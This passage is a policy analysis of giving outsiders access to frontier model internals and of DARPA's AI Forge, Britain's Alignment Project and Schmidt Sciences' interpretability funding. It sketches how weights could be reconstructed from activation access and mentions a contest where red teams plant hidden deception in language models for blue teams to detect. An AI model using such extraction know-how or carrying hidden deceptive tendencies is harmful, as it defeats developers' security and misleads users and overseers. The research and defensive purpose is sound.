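*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that access to activations makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and in some cases its weights. For example, suppose one step of a model takes two activations, a and b, and produces 3a + b and 2a + 5b. The weights are 3, 1, 2 and 5, and an outsider can find all four with two experiments. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives 3 and 2, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives 1 and 5. A real step may have thousands of inputs, but the same method works with thousands of experiments.

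NNsight lets users set the input to a step and read its output, so a developer that offered every NNsight function would be open to this attack. Limits on downloads would help, because an attacker who wants an exact copy has to obtain about as much data as the weights contain. For a model of 810 gigabytes, a limit of one gigabyte a day per account would make the theft take more than two years. But an attacker with 100 accounts would need about eight days, so the developer would have to check who its users were. It would also have to watch for unusual patterns of use, since a limit low enough to stop every theft might also stop someone from collecting activations for an SAE.

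Download limits offer less protection against imitation. Without copying the weights, a competitor might train its own model to reproduce a developer's activations, which could teach it more than the answers alone. Bau and colleagues say their approach would prevent copying, but that would not necessarily stop competitors from learning something useful.

Outsiders could also use the access to do harm. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that open inspection could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. *Expanding External Access* notes that changing activations can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss, which is as strong a reason to keep criminals from doing it as to let safety evaluators do it.

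Guarding against these risks conflicts with one of the proposal's main aims. Bau and colleagues want "permissionless innovation", in which a start-up can build on a model's internals without its developer's approval. Checking identities and restricting experiments would make the system safer, but would also give the developer more control over who may study its models. *Expanding External Access* recommends technical, legal and physical safeguards. These include having researchers work at the developer's offices, an arrangement that would suit a few trusted evaluators much better than hundreds of doctoral students. A neutral body could approve users instead, but the developer would still have to trust that body with its most valuable property.

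### Cost and the developers' response

A developer would need a separate copy of the model for outsiders, because experiments that save and change activations would slow the service for paying customers. A closed model with 5 trillion weights at one byte each, a size chosen only for illustration, would need 36 of the chips that NDIF uses, so the developer would need five eight-chip servers. At $4 per chip-hour, the servers would cost about $1.4 million a year. The developer would also need engineers to adapt the software to its systems and security staff to watch the users. During a shortage, it might value the chips at more than the market price.

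That is a lot for a university but little for a frontier developer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their system with companies' need for secrecy in mind, and encouraged them to offer this kind of access in their products. NDIF still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services whose users can send inputs and receive outputs but can't observe the calculation, and no frontier developer appears to have adopted the standard. At least one such developer has been able to offer remote inspection to its own staff for years through Garçon, though that tool would need a safer design before outsiders could use it.

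Developers have preferred to choose who gets access to their models, as OpenAI does in its programme for outside assessors. This may be enough to check a particular safety claim, but it does not let a researcher unknown to OpenAI test an idea the company has not considered.

Developers fear losing secrets, and may not want outsiders to publish faults in their best products. These concerns, rather than the cost of extra servers, are probably why they restrict access. Governments are therefore more likely to get access by making it a condition of something developers want, such as a large public contract, than by paying for more computing. They could start with approved researchers, a few kinds of experiment and a model that a developer has already replaced, whose secrets would be worth less to a thief.

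## Government grants and what they ask researchers to study

Computing grants let researchers choose their own questions, but with a research programme a government can set the questions and direct its money to work that companies leave undone. AI Forge, the joint programme of the military research agency DARPA and the NSF, tries to do this for interpretability and the related subjects of AI control (keeping AI systems within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack).

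### How AI Forge came about

The Trump administration proposed the programme in *America's AI Action Plan*, which it unveiled on 23 July 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In one clause, it told DARPA to lead work on the three subjects with the NSF and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. Bau and colleagues had asked for federal interpretability funding four months earlier, but so had others, and it is unclear whose advice influenced the plan.

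In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The result was DARPA's *AI Forge*, a list of 15 "challenges", five in each of three subjects. DARPA published the list on 1 June with an announcement, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), that invited universities to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 replied within three weeks. DARPA takes this as proof of urgent national demand for the programme, but a reply of up to eight pages took a university little effort. The number of replies shows that universities want the money, but it doesn't show that the research is neglected.

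DARPA makes the usual economic argument for public funding. It argues that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies do not concentrate on them, "leaving them underfunded and under-explored". The programme's manager, Marge (2026), wrote in *Frontier AI for National Security* that "The market will not solve this organically." In his account, companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have a broad focus but little computing power, so neither is well placed to do risky research that needs both breadth and computing power. He gave no estimate of how much companies already do.

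One weakness in the argument is that the US government is also a large customer. If the armed forces refused to buy AI systems whose decisions nobody could audit, auditing tools would have immediate commercial value and developers would compete to supply them. But the government can require only what suppliers know how to make, and DARPA describes the most promising interpretability research as "academic proofs-of-concept". Grants could fund the research needed before suppliers can build these tools.

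DARPA also hopes to reduce the risk enough that companies take over the research. In the earlier example, a developer pays only if it thinks the chance of success is above 10 per cent, so a grant that raised its estimate from 5 to 15 per cent would persuade it to pay.

### The terms

AI Forge's terms changed between the request for information in June and the first call for proposals. The June figures come from DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), and the later ones come from *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website.

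| | Request for information | First call for proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each project | $750,000 to $3 million or more | At most $1.5 million, including overheads |
| Length | Up to one year | 12 months |
| Limit per university | One response | One proposal, on one challenge |
| Results | Shared within the forum, preferably as open source | Permissive open-source licence |
| Nationality | Key staff expected to be US citizens or permanent residents | Lead researchers must be; other foreign staff need approval |
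| Computing | Not specified | Cloud computing or credits for using models |

Universities list the computing separately from their main cost estimate, so it seems to come on top of the $1.5 million. That makes the offer more generous than it looks, especially for experiments on large models.

The change in licensing also affects who can use the results. Results that only the programme's members can use are a club good, and the members include some of the richest companies in the world. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which DARPA prefers, makes the software a public good by letting anyone use it. Members may still get it first, since Marge's slides list "early software releases" among the things shared through the forum.

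Limiting each university to one proposal spreads the money widely, but it does not favour the universities with the most interpretability researchers. A university with three strong groups has to choose between them, and between interpretability, control and robustness. The choice needs the endorsement of administrators, who may know more about winning defence contracts than about AI. Researchers who are not chosen can still co-lead bids from other universities, and there is no limit on how many they can join. The participants in August 2026 included Northeastern, where David Bau works, but not Stanford, where Christopher Potts works.

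Each foreign staff member, including permanent residents, has to submit a justification and two identity documents, and needs approval before the team can present its proposal. Many doctoral students in American computer science come from abroad, so the rule could shrink an already small pool of researchers or slow a team down. The proposed work must qualify as fundamental research, which in American policy normally means research whose results scientists can publish. The restriction therefore makes more sense as a way to protect what researchers might learn during the project, such as how the military uses AI, than as a way to protect the results.

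### Still waiting for the first awards

Teams first submit a five-page summary to Riverside Research, which manages the competition. A Governing Council picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who negotiate subcontracts with Riverside Research. At the end of the year, the winners demonstrate their results to the council, which gives it some evidence beyond what they promised, but only after the money has been spent.

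In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* later described the first round as closed. By the time GovSignals published *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the programme had drawn up a second list of challenges and promised a new timetable for 23 October. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals appears to have named any winners.

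More than a year passed between the Action Plan and the first project. That is quick for a government that had to organise a workshop, three agencies and a new forum, and later rounds should be faster. DARPA asked universities whether they could sign a subcontract within 30 days. But interpretability research can move faster than grants do. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published the J-lens, outsiders improved it, and Anthropic's fellowship programme improved it again. DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months, so it will revise a 12-month project's question twice before the project finishes.

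### Five challenges and the developers' own plans

The first five interpretability challenges are all practical. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning tools that help people in particular jobs understand a system, predict failures and decide what to do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a similar change of direction.

| DARPA's challenge | Similar work by developers | What would be different |
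|---|---|---|
| Find what inside a model causes a decision, and predict how it will behave under stress | Anthropic looks for the causes of incidents and wants to predict the effects of training | A general science of causes, tested on more than one company's models |
| Explain failures that develop over many steps, without seeing the model's internals | Google DeepMind has explained strange behaviour by changing instructions | Methods for customers and investigators who have no access to the weights |
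| Produce explanations automatically and keep checking that they are true | Anthropic translates activations into text and uses such tools in monitoring | Explanations for different kinds of user, covering images, sound and other sensors |
| Trace an AI agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools | OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their agents and investigate misbehaviour | A record of the whole system that an outside operator can audit |
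| Judge AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Not among their stated interpretability priorities | Almost everything, though most of it is not interpretability |

Government grants and developers' own research overlap most on automatic explanations and agents. Developers sell agents and depend on them, so they have a strong reason to find out why agents misbehave. DARPA warns that automation can produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", and Anthropic has similar reservations about its own tools. A grant in either area is most likely to add to developers' work if it pays for independent checking. For example, a university team could hide a known fact in an open-weight model and see whether the automatic explanation includes it.

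The challenge on causes is more ambitious. DARPA wants a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", and suggests that the same tools might extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data. Public money could sustain the search for fuller explanations that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have cut back, but a year and $1.5 million are not much for a problem that larger teams with better access failed to solve. A project that tests causes in one narrow kind of decision is more likely to finish.

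The government's needs differ most from a developer's when it has to explain a failure without access to the model's internals. A developer can examine those internals, but armies that bought the model and accident investigators usually can't, so they have to work from records of what the system did.

An investigator might find the cause of an agent's failure by replaying it. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake at the end of 200 steps, but rarely makes it when it starts the task again. The investigator restores the situation after step 100 and lets the agent continue 20 times. If it usually fails again, the cause probably lies in the first 100 steps, so the investigator tries step 50 next. If it usually succeeds, the cause lies later, so the investigator tries step 150. Halving the range each time takes about eight rounds, or 160 replays, to find the step.

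Simple replay can find the cause of a failure only if one step caused it and the investigator can restore the earlier situation exactly. If the agent drifted gradually, the failure rate would rise a little at every stage and no single step would stand out. DARPA mentions failures from gradual drift, so simple replay will not be enough. The research suits universities because it needs no access to secret weights. A developer has little incentive to pay for it, because better evidence about failures makes it easier for a customer to blame the developer.

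The last challenge is to find ways to check AI-generated proofs, experiments and explanations when the AI knows more than the people checking. This problem is important, but a team could solve it without explaining how a model works. DARPA seems to agree, since the second list moves the subject to a new heading, "AI Assurance". Counting all five challenges as interpretability funding would therefore have overstated the total.

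The second list has only two interpretability challenges, predicting emerging failures and establishing their causes. Both are closer than the earlier topics to monitoring and incident investigation, the work developers already find most urgent. The two titles are broad enough to include most of the earlier topics, so DARPA may only have reorganized its list. But if it did narrow the agenda, it kept the research that private funders are most likely to support.

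### Who should choose the questions?

Companies helped choose these challenges and seem to have a continuing role. According to Marge's slides, the frontier companies sit on a Scientific Advisory Board, which appears to have a say in the challenges and in which projects are selected. The companies also supply liaison staff and credits for using their models. DARPA warned universities that company representatives might read their June submissions.

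Governments have good reasons to involve AI developers in choosing what research to fund. Developers know which problems arise in models that outsiders have not seen, and which ideas they have tried without success. A researcher who works alone on a small open model may spend a year solving a problem that no longer exists. Developers also have to adopt a method before it can make their products safer, and they are more likely to adopt one they asked for.

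The danger is that developers steer the grant money towards research they would have paid for anyway, even if they act in good faith. Suppose eight companies are choosing between three projects, each costing 10, with the following invented benefits.

| Project | Gain to each company | Gain to all eight | Gain to everyone else | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared tool for tracing agents | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
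| Checks on published methods | 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Tests that expose faults in the companies' products | −1 | −8 | 20 | 12 |

All three projects are worth more than they cost. The companies would rank the tracing tool first and the tests last. They could share the cost of the tool and still gain a net 6, but they would never pay for the other two. If the companies can agree to share costs, a grant for the tool adds nothing, but a grant for either of the others leaves society 2 better off.

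If the companies can't agree, the tool becomes the best use of public money, because nobody else will pay for it and it leaves society 6 better off. DARPA relies on similar reasoning when it calls the programme's research "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals can share the results without losing an advantage. Company influence is more of a problem for the third kind of project than for the first, because eight rivals will rarely agree to recommend research that makes all of them look bad.

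The challenge to explain a model's failures without access to its internals suggests that the agencies did not simply accept the companies' wishes, since such methods would help customers hold developers to account. A less favourable reading is that the challenge lets the government avoid asking developers for that access. The first round offers researchers model credits, which normally buy a model's answers but not access to its activations. Unless the companies also provide access to internals, researchers studying the internal causes of decisions will have to use open-weight models.

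It would be better for companies to advise on what is already known and for officials to choose the projects. DARPA could ask each company in confidence whether it has already tried an idea or expects to try it within a year. A company might conceal its plans to get free research, but DARPA would still find some duplication from eight separate answers.

The companies have other reasons to take part. DARPA tells them they will gain credibility in national security and benefit from "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". Marge's slides also list a "talent pool". A company that follows a project for a year will know which of the project's students to hire.

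The programme also aims to speed up military use of AI. DARPA hypothesises that research on these subjects will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Marge's *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026) is a letter to universities, and the people who shared it on an AI safety forum thought it crucial that alignment research reach military applications. If the armed forces are going to use these systems anyway, auditable ones are safer. But if officials would otherwise have held back out of distrust, a somewhat better explanation of the systems could lead them to take more risk. DARPA would count the wider use as a success, though an opponent of AI weapons would consider it a harmful spillover.

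### Britain's pooled fund

Britain's Alignment Project has more than £27 million in funding, some of it from companies and foundations rather than taxpayers. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. It said its money would not affect which projects the fund selected, but would let the fund support more of those it had already vetted.

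This arrangement addresses company influence over research more directly than AI Forge does. A company that wants to influence the research agenda can spend the money on its own staff, so a gift to a fund it does not control is more likely to pay for different research. The fund still has a reason to be careful, because OpenAI may decide whether to give again after seeing what the first projects found.

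Pooling public and private money can add research if the government keeps its share the same after private donors join. Suppose a fund has ranked 100 applications and has enough public money for the best 40. If a company's gift pays for the next 10, those projects owe their funding to the company. But if the government cuts its contribution in response, and the fund can again support only 40 projects, the gift has only saved taxpayers money.

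The Alignment Project funds interpretability among several other subjects, with grants that typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Its £27 million total does not show how much goes to interpretability, but a tenth would be £2.7 million, or about $3.6 million. AI Forge could spend a similar amount. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, and if it made six at the $1.5 million limit and gave a third of them to interpretability, that would be $3 million. Both figures are guesses meant to suggest the scale, and either would be less than a tenth of the $40 million a year that Anthropic's interpretability team would cost at $1 million a person.

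### Could philanthropy do this instead?

Philanthropies have enough money to replace programmes of this size. Six AI Forge awards would cost $9 million, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend in 2026. Schmidt Sciences is smaller, but Manifund estimated that Schmidt's AI safety grants would total $20 million in 2026, enough to fund 13 projects at AI Forge's maximum award.

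Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme that has a more specific target than DARPA's and concentrates on deception by language models, including excessive deference to users and advice the model internally represents as harmful. In the foundation's contest, red teams set up the deception and blue teams try to detect it.

Because the blue teams do not know what to look for, the contest tests whether interpretability helps with unfamiliar problems. Suppose a blue team examines 20 models, 10 of which have a hidden tendency to deceive users. By reading the models' answers, it correctly identifies six of the 10 and wrongly flags two honest models. With interpretability tools, it identifies eight and still wrongly flags two. The tools added two detections, but without the first result the team could have credited them with all eight.

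A contest like this produces the kind of validation that experts ranked well above finding more features. Its main limitation is that a red team's deception may differ from deception that arises naturally in training. The red team's version may be easier to detect if the method used to create it leaves an obvious trace, or harder if the team works to hide it.

Schmidt Sciences is paying for interpretability research without government support, which weakens the claim that only public money can fill the funding gap. Philanthropies can also support researchers of any nationality and avoid the months DARPA needed to set up its forum. But they are not always quicker, since Schmidt Sciences had not named any grant winners by 1 November 2026.

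Foundations can't require developers to open their models as a condition of a public contract, as a government can, and they have no realistic military data to offer. They can also change their priorities whenever their donors do. A handful of foundations provide most of the money, so an idea they all dislike has no other source of funding. A government programme with different reviewers gives that idea another chance, which is a modest argument for having both.

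### Did the money change anything?

An interpretability grant can change what researchers study, what they publish or how many researchers there are. AI Forge, the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences seem to differ in how well they do each of these.

The easiest thing for a funder to change is what researchers study. DARPA accepts only proposals that address one of its challenges, and teams in the Schmidt contest must detect deception they did not design. Both could move researchers from inventing methods to testing them. But the leader of an AI Forge project has to spend only 20 per cent of their time on it, so the rest of their work could stay the same. The Alignment Project is a broad fund, so it can attract people from neighbouring fields who have never worked on alignment.

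Grants to universities probably have less effect on publication, because academics already want to publish papers. Funders can use a licence condition to get them to release usable software as well, and a contest can produce a public record of methods that failed, if the organisers report every team's score. None of the three programmes appears to pay developers to publish findings they would rather keep secret, although the gap between private and public benefit may be largest for such findings.

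The number of researchers is the hardest thing to change. A one-year AI Forge award is too short to train a doctoral student, so a university will mostly assign students and staff it already has. Some may come from other parts of AI, which would still add people to interpretability. If DARPA expects to renew successful projects, it could say so in advance so that universities can hire people for longer terms. Small grants to newcomers, which the Alignment Project can make, are more likely to add researchers than large grants to established groups.

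These predictions are based on the rules, and the results could contradict them. Until DARPA names its winners, outsiders cannot tell which challenges attracted good proposals, whether the winning teams already worked on those subjects, or whether they would have found money elsewhere. It will take longer to learn whether a developer or an agency uses what the teams produce.

In June, DARPA asked every university to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest. Publishing the totals would show where researchers wanted to work before any funding arrived. DARPA could also track the teams that reach Pitch Day but don't win a grant. Their later work would be the best available guide to what the winners would have done without one, though the council presumably thought the winners were better. The Alignment Project could track applicants just above and below its cutoff for the same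 purpose.

Even then, one round would prove little. Suppose six teams win and 12 finalists lose, and a year later four of the winners and four of the losers have moved to a new topic. Two-thirds of the winners moved, compared with one-third of the losers, which looks like a large effect. But if the grants made no difference and the same eight teams would have moved anyway, a random draw of six winners would include at least four of them about one time in five. DARPA would need to keep the same records for several rounds and combine the results before it could distinguish an effect of the grants from chance.
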